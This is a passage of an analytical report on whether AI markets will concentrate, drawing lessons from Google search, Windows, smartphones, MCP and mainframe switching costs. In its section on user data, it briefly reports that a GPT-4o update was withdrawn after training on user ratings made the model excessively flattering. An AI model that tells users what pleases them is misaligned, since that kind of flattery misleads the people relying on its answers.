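User data is the last of the six assets that Azoulay and colleagues expect to protect large AI companies. People who use a model generate data that its developer can use to improve it, and a better model attracts more users. If this data feedback loop runs long enough, rivals may be unable to catch up even with plenty of money.

Google has handled at least 80% of American searches since 2009. It pays phone makers and browser companies to make Google the default, the search engine people get unless they change a setting. A forecaster who compares AI with search needs to know how much of Google's lead came from data and how much from those payments, because an AI company could have one advantage without the other.

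### How the loop works

A search engine copies web pages into an index, then finds and ranks the pages that match each query. Clicks are a better guide to whether people want a page than its text is. If most people who search for "jaguar speed" ignore the first result, open the third and don't come back for another, the third result probably belongs at the top. There, the next person finds the answer sooner and is a little more likely to keep using that search engine, which brings in more clicks. More users also bring in more advertising revenue, which pays for engineers and for placement on more devices.

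Clicks help most with rare queries. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, measured this on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, by following 43,991 new search terms for a year and recording how often people clicked the top result. Interest in a news story can fade for its own reasons, so they counted only the changes in clicks that came from Bing putting a different page on top. After n searches for a term, its click rate had risen by about

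0.0056 × (n^0.054 − 1) / 0.054

The click rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of past searches for a term, so each doubling of that number adds a similar amount. The first hundred searches raise the click rate by about 2.9 percentage points. After 10,000 searches, another hundred add about 0.01 points.

A huge search engine therefore has almost no advantage over a medium-sized one on common queries. It does have an advantage on rare ones, and more than 38% of searches on Bing are for terms that people search fewer than 100 times a year.

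### When the loop protects a leader

The feedback loop protects a leader only while extra data still improves the product. A spelling checker that learns from people's typing errors will soon have seen nearly all the common ones, and then a rival with a tenth of the users works about as well. Extra data keeps improving a search engine for much longer, because people keep searching for new events and products.

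Rivals may also be able to get the data without having the users. A digital map company, for example, can pay drivers to record the roads. A search company can't get query data this way, because it can't hire enough people to type the queries that the public will type next week.

Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), distinguish learning across users from learning within a single user. A search engine learns across users. One person's clicks improve the results for everyone, so a large company can offer each new customer a better product. This kind of learning can tip a market toward one firm. A music service that learns one listener's taste improves only for that listener. This ties customers to the firm they already use, and a small firm can do it as well as a large one.

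### Google's rise and its payments for default placement

AltaVista, one of the first search engines to cover the full text of much of the web, opened in December 1995. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) also names HotBot and Lycos among the many search engines of the late 1990s. Google joined them in 1998 and won users with a clean page and better results. It ranked pages partly by how many other pages linked to them, which required no click data. Google started with almost no users and overtook companies that had millions, so the data feedback loop didn't protect the early leaders.

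The search market still looked open in July 2005, when it was ten years old. The audience-measurement firm comScore put Google at about 36% of American searches, Yahoo at about 30% and Microsoft at about 15%, which gives an HHI of at least 2,421. The AI market will be about ten years old at the end of 2031.

Google changed its contract with Apple in the same year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). The original license had let Apple preload other search engines. Google worried that Yahoo might replace it and began paying Apple a share of its advertising revenue to be the only default in the Safari browser. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked to be free to choose another default and still get paid, and Google refused.

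Google made similar contracts for Android phones. Manufacturers got its app store for free if they put Google's search box on the home screen and preinstalled Chrome, which uses Google as its default search engine. Samsung, Motorola and the big American phone carriers also got a share of advertising revenue. In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion for default placement, almost four times all its other search costs combined.

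About half of American queries went through the browsers and search boxes that these contracts covered. Another 20% came through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves. Users can change the default, but few do, and many don't know there is one.

Google's share of American queries was 80% in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020. On phones, where changing the default is harder, its share was nearly 95%. Bing came second with 6% overall and 1.3% on phones. These figures come from court findings and may not be comparable with comScore's, so part of the jump after 2005 may be due to different counting methods.

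### The antitrust case

The Department of Justice sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text ads that appear beside results. American law allows a company to win a monopoly with a better product, but Mehta objected to Google's long-term exclusive contracts, which kept rivals from the best way to reach users and therefore from the data those users produce. He found that Google had trained one part of its ranking system on thirteen months of user data, an amount that Microsoft would need more than seventeen years to collect.

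Google disagrees about why it won the search market, arguing in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026) that people use it "because they want to, not because they’re forced to" and that Apple and Mozilla testified that they chose it for its quality.

In September 2025, Mehta refused the government's requests to make Google sell Chrome and stop paying for placement. His final judgment, from December 5, 2025, bars exclusive contracts and limits default contracts to one year. It also makes Google share some of its search data and supply search results to competitors, including AI companies that plan to compete with search engines. These rules last six years, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026).

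Mehta let the payments continue because he worried that a ban would hurt the companies that receive them. He also acknowledged that Google can outbid everyone else because it makes more money from each search. The Department of Justice argues that he should have decided first whether competition could recover without a ban. Vaheesan, whose organization filed a brief supporting the government, thinks the remedies let Google keep the means it used to break the law.

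Google filed its notice of appeal in January 2026 and asked the appeals court in May to reverse the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported that the government and a group of states appealed in February. They want the payment ban. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides asked the court to hear arguments as soon as December 9. The appeals court usually takes about a year from the notice of appeal to a decision, so a ruling could come in 2027. In the trial court, the two sides are still arguing over how to carry out the remedies.

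The case record dates the market from AltaVista:

| Age | Date | Leader's share | Firms above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2000 | No comparable figure | Not known |
| 10 years | 2005 | Google, about 36% | 3 |
| 14 years | 2009 | Google, 80% | 1 or 2 |
| 25 years | 2020 | Google, nearly 90% | 1 |

Nothing has ended Google's lead. The twenty-year share is between the last two rows. In both web search and cloud computing, concentration at age ten was a poor guide to later concentration. A forecast from the ten-year row for search would have been three large firms, which was badly wrong. The ten-year row for cloud computing was misleading in the other direction, because Amazon then seemed to be pulling away from everyone else.

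### Separating data, defaults, habit and quality

Allcott and colleagues found that 96% of their participants did most of their searches on Google before the experiment, which took place in early 2024. They recruited Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop computer, and 1,461 of them stayed to the end. A browser extension recorded which search engine each person used.

Some participants had to choose a search engine and received instructions for changing the default. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group chose Bing. On this evidence, few people use Google just because changing the default is too much trouble.

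People who had tried Bing were much more likely to choose it. Another group was offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users switched. When they then had to choose a search engine without being paid, 33% stayed with Bing. That is about 19% of everyone offered the money, compared with 1.2% of the people who only had to choose. In a later survey of those who had stayed, two-thirds said Bing was better than they had expected.

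A third group could earn $10 by switching to Bing for two days, and nobody reminded them to switch back. Two months later, 46% of those who had accepted the offer still used Bing. Of those who stayed, 38% said they wanted to, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. Habit keeps people with a default, but it would do the same for Bing if Bing were the default.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to simulate the American desktop market. Google had 89% of the two companies' combined searches, and Bing had 11%.

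| Change to the market | Effect on Bing's share |
|---|---|
| Everyone pays attention and can switch for free | −0.2 points |
| Everyone also knows how good Bing is | +13 points |
| New Chrome users see a screen asking them to choose | +1.3 points |
| Bing becomes the default in every browser | +39 points |
| Bing receives Google's data on queries and clicks | Close to zero |

In the second simulation, Google still has 76% of the market. Most of its desktop lead therefore comes from people who prefer it even when they know Bing. Wrong beliefs about Bing account for nearly all of the other 13 points. Defaults help those beliefs persist because people who start with Google never find out what Bing is like.

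The 39 points show how powerful defaults are, but making Bing the default everywhere would cost the average consumer the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would stay with Bing out of inattention. Allcott and colleagues suggest a compromise in which people start with Bing and choose for themselves after some time. This would lower Google's share by 15 points and leave consumers about as well off as before.

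Data seems to matter much less for market share than default settings. If Bing had Google's data, people would click its top result 24.8% of the time instead of 23.5%. Google collects as much data in thirteen months as Bing does in seventeen years, or about 16 times as much. That is only four doublings, and each adds a similar small amount to the click rate.

Users also don't react much to small changes in quality. For some of the people who had been paid to try Bing, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results on every page, which made them noticeably worse. Bing's share fell by 3.4 points, which could be chance, although the data are also consistent with a fall of 9 points. A data feedback loop needs data to improve the product and a better product to attract users, and both effects look weak in desktop search.

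The other studies emphasize the role of data in search quality more. Tobias Klein and colleagues kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied how much user data it had. They found that a small engine can produce results about as good as Google's if it has enough data, and that the difference in quality comes mostly from less popular queries. Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi used search records from Yahoo and found that results improve faster when the company also has longer histories of individual users. According to Allcott and colleagues, Schaefer and Sapi's figures imply that going from one search for a term to 5,000 raises the click rate by 3 to 5 points, compared with 6.1 points on Bing, so the estimates are fairly similar. Neither Klein and colleagues nor Schaefer and Sapi tested whether better results would make people switch search engines, which is what matters for concentration.

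Allcott and colleagues call their analysis of data more speculative than the rest. It covers new search terms on desktop computers and estimates how more data would affect Bing today. It can't show how much Google's products owe to two decades of data, or how much revenue from Google's lead went into research. The researchers also have ties to Microsoft and Google. Microsoft supplied the search records, three of the five had worked at its research arm, and one had consulted for Google in litigation.

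Together, the studies suggest that data improved Google's results on rare queries, that most of its users chose it for its quality, and that default settings kept many of the rest from trying anything else. They provide much weaker evidence of a feedback loop than the usual account of Google implies.

### User data in AI models

In AI, better products seem to attract customers quickly, at least among businesses, which pay extra for closed models and have moved their API spending fast. So if use also made models much better, the feedback loop would be dangerous to rivals.

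Goldstein and Salib argue that the data feedback loop in web search mostly doesn't carry over to AI. Models used to improve mainly by training on more text, and user conversations were one possible source of it. Labs now rely on reinforcement learning in artificial environments, and a lab can build more of these without having more users, much as a map company can hire drivers to collect data.

Goldstein and Salib also think training on users' preferences eventually makes a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to this. People like agreement, so a model trained on their approval can learn to agree with them.

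The history of market shares fits the argument that user data is not decisive. OpenAI has had far more users than Anthropic since ChatGPT's launch, but Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic has overtaken it in share of enterprise API spending.

Business customers also give the labs little data to learn from. By default, OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on what customers send through their APIs, because companies don't want their documents in a model that competitors can use. Consumer chats are a bigger source, since both labs can train on them unless the user opts out. Any feedback loop would be strongest in the consumer market, which the forecast doesn't cover, though a lab could use what it learns from consumers to improve the models it sells to businesses.

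If returns to user data in AI were logarithmic, as they are in search, Anthropic's lead in the API market would give it only a small advantage. Its 55% of API spending is 1.8 times OpenAI's 31%, which is less than one doubling. ChatGPT has a larger lead among consumers, with at least eight times as many chatbot sessions as any rival, or about three doublings. Nobody has published a measurement of these returns for AI models, so the comparison with search only shows how large a lead would have to be to matter if they were logarithmic.

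The best evidence that AI products improve with use comes from coding. In September 2025 Cursor, which made a code editor, described how it trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, and each accepted or rejected suggestion became training data. Cursor released new versions of the model several times a day. One version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

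This is a data feedback loop that works across users, but it didn't win Cursor the market. A year later, most spending on AI coding tools went to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so a better underlying model seems to have mattered more than data from millions of programmers. Those two companies now see much of the world's AI-assisted programming and could use the same method on a larger scale. They also get a clearer signal than a thumbs-up from whether the code runs and whether the programmer keeps it.

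Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could matter again as labs train models for work that is hard to simulate. They imagine a model learning an electrician's job by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do. They doubt that this would favor the company with the most users, since a lab could pay the electricians.

Azoulay and colleagues, by contrast, expect user data to help concentrate the industry. The growing importance of reinforcement learning has since weakened their argument and helped settle the question, but another change in training methods could reopen it.

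Evans knows of no mechanism today that would give one lab a lead its rivals could never match. He thinks the most obvious thing that could create one is continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from its work after release. Each customer's work would then make the model better for the next customer. Evans also mentions data that labs can't find on the web, such as what happens inside a company's accounting system, but notes that every large lab can try to buy it.

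Continual learning would affect concentration only if it worked across customers. A model that learned how one bank approves loans would help that bank, but the bank would not want its rivals to benefit. Companies would probably insist that whatever a model learns from them be kept separate, as they do with their documents today. General skills, such as using a popular program reliably, would be easier to share. If labs were allowed to pool these skills, AI could have a stronger feedback loop than search, because business customers respond to quality more readily than search users do.

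### What memory does

Chatbots increasingly remember facts about each user, such as their job, their projects and how they like answers written. This is learning within a single user. Someone who has used ChatGPT for a year may find Claude worse at first because it lacks this information, but what ChatGPT remembers about them doesn't improve it for anyone else. Evans makes the same distinction when he says that memory is stickiness, not a network effect.

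Memory would therefore slow changes in market share without necessarily favoring the leader. If it had arrived in 2023, it would have helped OpenAI keep its customers. Today it helps Anthropic in the API market and OpenAI among consumers. But it could be weak protection for either company, since a user can ask one chatbot to write down what it knows about them and paste the answer into another.

### Who controls the defaults for AI assistants

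Companies that own phones, browsers and office software can place an AI assistant in front of people who have never chosen one. Google does this with Gemini in Android and Chrome, and Meta does it with Meta AI in WhatsApp and Instagram. Evans thinks ordinary users see little difference between chatbots and attributes the rapid gains of Gemini and Meta AI to distribution. In search, too, defaults most influenced people who knew little about the alternatives.

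Google has also paid for placement on other companies' devices. One of its executives testified in April 2025 that it had been paying Samsung since January to preinstall Gemini. Mehta's judgment bars Google from making such contracts exclusive but still lets it pay for placement. The Department of Justice says AI products could threaten Google's dominance in search, and warns that Google could use its monopoly profits to stop them while the appeal goes on.

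Apple has let Siri pass some questions to ChatGPT since late 2024. In January 2026 it announced that its next models, including those behind a new Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini models. The two companies said that Apple's devices and private servers would continue to run these features, so Google may have won the placement without getting the data, whereas in search it got both.

Microsoft builds its assistant, Copilot, into Windows and Office. Copilot originally ran on OpenAI's models, but in September 2025 Microsoft began offering Anthropic's for some features. This kind of default doesn't protect a frontier AI firm the way Safari's default search setting protects Google, because Microsoft can replace the model behind Copilot without users changing any settings.

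Defaults matter least in the API market. Developers name a model in each request, so there is no preset choice, and a company that spends millions on tokens has good reason to test alternatives. The forecast excludes business spending on Copilot and other ready-made assistants because these are applications. Google could therefore gain a lot among consumers from its control of Android and Chrome and still have a small share of enterprise API spending in 2031.

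## Applications that tie users to a platform: operating systems

Switching operating systems is harder than switching search engines, because a program written for one operating system won't run on another. Microsoft kept more than 90% of the market for PC operating systems in every year of the 1990s, mainly because of the programs written for its systems.

### How a market tips

A direct network effect makes a product more useful to each person as more people use it. A telephone, for example, becomes more useful to its owner with every friend who gets one. An indirect network effect works through other companies' products. One more Windows user does little for the others, but a large number of users attracts developers, whose programs make Windows more useful to everyone.

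Either effect can make a market tip, meaning that a lead past a certain size keeps growing until the rival has almost nobody left. Suppose 10 million people own computers, most of them on platform A and the rest on platform B. A developer with a program on A wants to know whether to port it, or rewrite it to run on B, which would cost $1 million. On either platform, one user in twenty pays $10 for the program, so it earns 50 cents per user. If B's share of users is s, porting pays when

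0.50 × s × 10,000,000 > 1,000,000

so B needs more than 20% of users.

If B has a 25% share, a port brings in $1.25 million. Developers port their programs, B's owners can run everything that A's owners can, and nothing in this example makes B shrink. If B has an 18% share, a port brings in $900,000, which is $100,000 less than it costs. Developers stop porting, new buyers who care about programs choose A, and B's share drops to, say, 12%, where a port would lose $400,000. B then survives only because some people like it for other reasons. Real programs vary in popularity, so a shrinking platform loses its niche programs first and declines more slowly than in this example.

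Porting a program to platform B becomes profitable once B's share of users exceeds a threshold, which equals the cost of porting divided by what the program would earn if everyone used B. A threshold of 20% would fall to about 7% if B's users spent three times as much on programs, or to 2% if the market had ten times as many users. A new platform starts with no users, so it is below any threshold and has to win over developers with promises.

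### Windows and the applications barrier

The best record of how applications tie users to an operating system is the *Findings of Fact* that Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued in 1999 in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft. Microsoft's lead began in 1981, when IBM chose MS-DOS for its first personal computers. By 1999 Microsoft had at least 95% of the market for operating systems on PCs with Intel-compatible chips, and its share would still have been well above 80% with Apple's Macs included.

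Jackson called what protected this share the "applications barrier to entry". Almost all the cost of a program is the fixed cost of writing it, which the developer can't recover if the program fails, so developers wrote first for the system with the most users. Each knew that a new system could succeed if enough others wrote for it, but few wanted to go first. Those who did had one advantage, since the only word processor on a new system gets all the customers there who want one. Once every category had its first program, that advantage was gone, and the new system had too little variety to draw people away from Windows.

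IBM tried to overcome the barrier with OS/2 Warp, an operating system it launched in late 1994. It spent tens of millions of dollars courting developers and tried to copy the Windows interfaces that programs rely on, so that Windows programs would run on OS/2. The copying failed because there were thousands of these interfaces and Microsoft kept adding more. IBM stopped courting developers in 1996 and sold OS/2 mainly to banks, at two and a half times the price of Windows 98.

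| Operating system | Applications | Position in the late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Over 70,000 | At least 95% of Intel-compatible PCs |
| Mac OS | Over 12,000 | Ran only on Apple's own computers |
| OS/2 Warp | About 2,500 at its peak | 10% at its peak, then a niche |
| BeOS | About 1,000 | About 750,000 users, nearly all of whom also had Windows |

BeOS, an operating system for editing sound and video, shows that a small platform can survive alongside a dominant one, because its users didn't have to give up Windows to use it.

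The barrier better explains how Microsoft kept its position than how it won it. Jackson pointed out that Microsoft never had to enter a market that one competitor already dominated. Microsoft still spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year persuading developers to write for Windows.

### The browser war

Netscape launched its web browser, Navigator, in December 1994, and Microsoft followed with Internet Explorer seven months later. A browser can compete with an operating system because developers can write programs that run inside it. Navigator ran on Windows, Macs and several other systems, so a program written for Navigator would run on all of them without porting. If enough good programs worked this way, people would stop caring which operating system they used. Sun Microsystems' Java software posed the same threat to Windows.

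In 1999 this was still only a possibility. Jackson found that no browser yet offered developers enough to build a full office program, and he expected the change to take several years. Microsoft's executives had taken the possibility seriously much earlier. One vice president declared that "Netscape pollution must be eradicated," according to FindLaw.

Microsoft fought Netscape mostly through distribution. It gave Internet Explorer away and built it into Windows, and its licenses barred PC makers from removing it. AOL made Internet Explorer its subscribers' browser in return for a place on the Windows desktop. Microsoft also threatened to stop making Office for the Mac, which Apple badly needed, until Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer the Mac's default browser. Netscape Navigator's usage share fell from over 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, while Internet Explorer's rose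 from about 5% to 36%. In late 1998, AOL agreed to buy Netscape.

In *United States v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously upheld the central ruling that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its operating system monopoly. It reversed the ruling that Microsoft had also tried to monopolize browsers, and threw out Jackson's order to split the company in two. The judges held that the government didn't need to prove that Navigator would have become a real alternative to Windows. That is a sensible rule for a court, but nobody knows whether the applications barrier would have held if Microsoft had competed only on quality, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

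Internet Explorer won the browser war but later lost its lead. Evans thinks Microsoft's victory didn't matter, because other companies built the web's valuable products on top of the browser.

### Why phones kept two systems

Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and the first Android phone went on sale a year later. Google develops Android, and other companies put it on their phones. According to the research firm Gartner, Android had about 70% of smartphone sales at the end of 2012 and 82% at the end of 2016, when the iPhone had 18%. Developers kept making iPhone apps, although a forecaster who considered only the history of Windows would have expected them to stop.

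Developers kept writing apps for the iPhone because Apple's customers were worth more to them. Apple sells mostly expensive phones to people who spend freely on apps. Sensor Tower estimated that in 2020 people spent almost twice as much in Apple's App Store as in Google's Play store, although there were far fewer iPhones than Android phones. The Play store doesn't operate in China, so this exaggerates the gap, but an iPhone owner was still worth several times as much to a developer as the average Android owner.

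The market was also so large that Apple's 18% share in the last three months of 2016 came to about 77 million phones, more than enough to pay for a second version of most apps. These are the two changes that lower the threshold in the example above. Most phone owners use one system, but developers write for both, so neither system has a large advantage in apps.

The threshold was still too high for a third smartphone system. Microsoft had about 3% of smartphone sales at the end of 2012, and its phones lacked many popular apps, the same problem that had once held back Microsoft's own competitors. Joe Belfiore, the Microsoft executive in charge, said in 2017 that the company had paid developers and even written apps for them, but that there were too few users for most companies to bother.

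The case records date the desktop market from MS-DOS in 1981 and the mobile market from the iPhone:

| Market | Age | Date | Leader's share | Firms above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 5 years | 1986 | No comparable figure | Not known |
| Desktop | 10 years | 1991 | Microsoft, over 90% | 1 |
| Desktop | 18 years | 1999 | Microsoft, at least 95% | 1 |
| Mobile | 5 years | Late 2012 | Google's Android, about 70% | 2 |
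| Mobile | 9 years | Late 2016 | Google's Android, about 82% | 2 |

The HHI was at least 8,100 for desktops at age ten, and about 7,000 for phones at age nine. Both leaders still hold their positions, although phones have made the desktop a smaller part of computing. Unlike in search and cloud computing, the figures at about ten years predicted later concentration well, because the market had already tipped. If AI had a strong indirect network effect, a forecaster could learn a lot about 2031 from its shares in 2026.

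### Must developers write for one model?

A Windows program contains thousands of calls to Windows, and porting it means replacing them all. A program that uses an AI model sends text over the internet and gets text back. To switch models, a developer changes the address and the model's name, adjusts the instructions, and tests whether the new model does the job as well as the old one. If this takes $10,000 of an engineer's time, the threshold in the earlier example would fall from 20% to 0.2%.

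The other half of the effect, in which applications tie users to a platform, is missing too. People bought Windows for its programs, but Evans argues that people who use an application built on a model neither know nor care which model it calls. He compares this with cloud computing, where Snapchat's users don't care whether it runs on Amazon's servers or Google's. Developers have good reasons to prefer one cloud or one model, but their choice gives the supplier no hold over their customers. Even TSMC's near-monopoly gives it little power over the software that runs on its chips.

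This is mostly right, but coding is an exception. Many programmers choose the model inside their coding tool and have strong opinions about it. But they care about how well the model writes code, and it doesn't write better code because other programmers chose it. If their work were used to train the model, that would be a data feedback loop, not a network effect. A network effect exists only if customers value a product for its popularity or for what its popularity attracts. Neither seems to matter much in the API market, where many businesses already use more than one lab's models.

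### Apps inside chatbots

The effect is more likely to appear in the assistants themselves. OpenAI has been trying to turn ChatGPT into a platform since October 2025, when it invited developers to build apps that people use inside a conversation (*Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK*, 2025). It went much further at its September 2026 developer conference, with a directory of apps, automatic recommendations during conversations, and always-on agents called Dots that keep working when the user's laptop is closed (Shipper, *Vibe Check*, 2026). Shipper thinks OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be an operating system for work. Developers can give their apps a place in ChatGPT's sidebar and build panels that users work in while they chat (杨, *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级*, 2026).

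ChatGPT's audience is large enough to attract developers. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. In December OpenAI said that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, on personal and business plans combined (송, 2026, *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*). That is about 8% of weekly users, up from the 5% Evans gave earlier in the year. In August Adobe put 70 of its tools into a ChatGPT plug-in (Bonifacic, 2026, *Adobe's new ChatGPT plugin brings 70 of its tools to OpenAI's chatbot*).

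OpenAI also lets people log in to other companies' products with their ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT* lists Airtable, GitLab, HubSpot, Notion, Supabase and Vercel among the first partners. If most people logged in to everything else this way, leaving ChatGPT would mean setting up all those logins again.

A less noticed announcement could do more for OpenAI's models. Shipper reports that people with a paid ChatGPT plan can now use it in about 15 partner apps. The subscription covers the AI, so a developer with few customers doesn't have to pay for each answer. An app's users would then have a reason to care which lab's model it calls, because they have already paid for one. A lab with 100 million subscribers could offer developers more of these customers than a lab with 10 million, and the developers' apps would make its subscription more valuable. This indirect network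 effect would favor OpenAI.

The effect might not show up in the forecast, because the money would arrive as subscriptions, which the API figures leave out. A developer could also accept Claude subscriptions, and fifteen partners is very few next to the 70,000 programs that protected Windows.

Evans doubts that app stores inside chatbots will tie anyone to one company. He argues that complicated products rarely fit into a simple standard window, because users soon hit an exception that needs the full product and a human decision. Companies also don't want to become invisible suppliers to someone else's chatbot. Instacart, the grocery delivery company, earns all its profit from showing ads, and it can't show them to customers who never open its app. Evans also asks whether anyone wants the same login for Tinder, Zillow and the software their employer uses for payroll.

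His stronger argument is about porting. If OpenAI and Google have different standards, a developer can support both with much less code than it takes to make an iPhone app and an Android app, and AI can write much of it. A market tips toward one platform only when developers have to choose, and ChatGPT's size gives them a reason to build for it but no reason to stay away from Claude or Gemini.

So far the shopping side of these platforms is small. AI accounted for less than 1% of Black Friday payments in 2026, 송 reports.

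### Open protocols

Developers have even less need to choose between assistants that share a standard. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) announced a free, published set of rules for connecting AI systems to other companies' data and tools. Before that, every connection needed its own code, so connecting five assistants to 1,000 services could take 5,000 connectors. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each assistant and each service needs only one, for a total of 1,005.

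Anthropic's competitors, including OpenAI, adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP). OpenAI's new platform also supports a proposed MCP standard that lets events in one app start work in ChatGPT. In December 2025 MCP moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. The new foundation had 305 member organizations by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

Use of MCP has grown very quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) counts more than 700 million downloads of the MCP developer kits in the month to November 23, up from just over 90 million a year earlier. Downloads exaggerate use, since automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly. Tool calls are a more direct measure, and *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January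 level. It doesn't give the January level, so the number of calls could still be modest. More than 10,000 MCP connectors work with Claude, according to *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026).

The connectors that work with Claude are less of a barrier to competitors than a similar number of programs on an operating system would be. A company that builds a connector for Claude has done most of the work of building one for ChatGPT.

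Some agents don't need connectors. The programmer Simon Willison writes that interest in MCP faded for a while in late 2025, when developers noticed that an agent with a command line could do most of the same things (Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*). He came back to MCP because connectors are easier to control than an agent with free access to the internet.

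Companies can still use a common standard to their own advantage by adding features that work only on their product. Evans recalls that Microsoft called this "embrace and extend". ChatGPT's sidebar panels are an example. Anthropic is also adding to the standard, but through the protocol itself. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes how companies such as Shopify and HubSpot supply Claude with written instructions for using their tools well. Other assistants could read the same instructions, so this makes Claude better without making it harder to leave. If the best apps came to depend on one assistant's private features, the threshold would rise again, which would be an early sign that the Windows case applies.

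Agents can also keep customers by learning how a company works and becoming part of its routines, which creates a switching cost even without outside developers.

### Is OpenAI the next Netscape?

People who expect OpenAI to lose its lead often compare it with Netscape. In December 2024, the technology writer John Gruber argued that generative AI would transform the world, but as a commodity, and that investors were making the same mistake with OpenAI that they had made with Netscape in 1995 (quoted in Willison, 2024).

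The comparison with Netscape fits the consumer market. Netscape's browser was hard to tell apart from its rival's, and Evans thinks chatbots have the same problem, because both products amount to an input box and an output box. The last successful new features in browsers were tabs and a combined bar for searches and addresses. As in 1995, the rivals, now Google and Meta, also own the platforms people already use. Ben-Zur, in *Why OpenAI could become the next Netscape*, warns that a company whose rival controls the layer beneath it can end up as an item on the rival's menu.

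The most obvious difference between Netscape and OpenAI is money. Netscape's revenue was about $530 million in 1997. OpenAI's was running at nearly $70 billion a year in September 2026, around sixty times as much after inflation, according to a report carried by DoNews' *OpenAI升级插件扩展支持侧边栏入口与自动化流程* (2026). OpenAI can pay for its own research and distribution, but it also spends enormous sums, so its revenue doesn't make it safe.

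Giving the product away also costs more than it did in the 1990s. Another copy of Internet Explorer cost Microsoft almost nothing, whereas every answer from a free chatbot uses chip time. Google and Meta can afford this, but their costs rise as people use their chatbots more.

OpenAI's rivals also depend on it and on one another in ways that Microsoft never depended on Netscape. Microsoft took a stake of about 27% in OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025, so it would lose money if OpenAI collapsed. It also sells Anthropic's models in Copilot. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and rent it computing power, even though Google competes with it. Ben-Zur thinks OpenAI's ties to Microsoft endanger it as well as protect it, because Microsoft can learn from OpenAI and sell AI to the same customers. But a company that profits from several labs has less reason to drive one of them out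 of business.

The comparison is weaker in the API market, where Anthropic took the lead without an operating system, browser or social network.

Netscape's story is also about the fate of one company, so it is little help in forecasting how concentrated the market would be afterward. If OpenAI disappeared from the API market and its 31% share went to the other sellers in proportion to their size, Anthropic would have about 80% and the HHI would rise from about 4,070 to about 6,500. If Google took all of OpenAI's share, as the Netscape comparison suggests, the HHI would rise to only about 4,600.

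## Switching costs: mainframes

In the 1960s, a bank with a mainframe, the large central computer that ran its accounts and payroll, depended mostly on programs its own staff had written for that machine. If the bank bought its next computer from another manufacturer, its staff had to rewrite those programs. It mattered little to the bank what computers anyone else used, whereas PC owners depended on programs that other companies had written for Windows.

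A switching cost is the money, time or risk involved in changing supplier. The customer may have to rewrite software, retrain staff, convert data and give up a discount for staying, and the new system may fail at a job the old one did reliably.

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) divides switching costs into learning costs, which a customer incurs once for each supplier, and transactional costs, which it incurs every time it moves. A company whose engineers already know two suppliers' products can shift work between them without retraining anyone, though it may still have to convert its data. Multi-homing therefore partly protects customers against lock-in.

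### Prices for new and old customers

Suppose it costs any manufacturer $100,000 a year to supply a computer, and changing manufacturer costs the customer $30,000. After the first year, the customer's supplier can charge just under $130,000. A competitor that offers the same computer for $100,000 saves the customer nothing once it has paid to switch, and a competitor that goes lower loses money. Manufacturers know that a customer will be worth an extra $30,000 later, so they compete for its first purchase until the price is $30,000 below cost:

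First year: $100,000 − $30,000 = $70,000

Second year: $100,000 + $30,000 = $130,000

The customer pays $200,000 over the two years, the same as if switching were free. Farrell and Klemperer use a model like this to show that switching costs don't have to hurt customers, but they doubt that real markets work this way. On balance they expect switching costs to raise prices, partly because companies with established customers have little reason to compete for each other's.

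The effect of switching costs on the number of firms depends on which customers an entrant wants to serve. A large entrant usually needs customers who already have a supplier and has to compensate them for moving, while a small one can survive on new customers. A small entrant may even find it easy to attract them, because an established firm that has to charge everyone the same price earns less from all its old customers when it cuts the price to attract new ones. The more old customers a firm has, the less it wants to cut its price, so large shares tend to shrink a little and small ones to grow.

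### IBM's System/360

IBM had about two-thirds of the American computer market in 1961, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM System/360*, but its product lines were incompatible with one another. A customer that outgrew a small IBM computer had to rewrite its programs for a larger one, and could just as well rewrite them for a computer from Honeywell or Univac.

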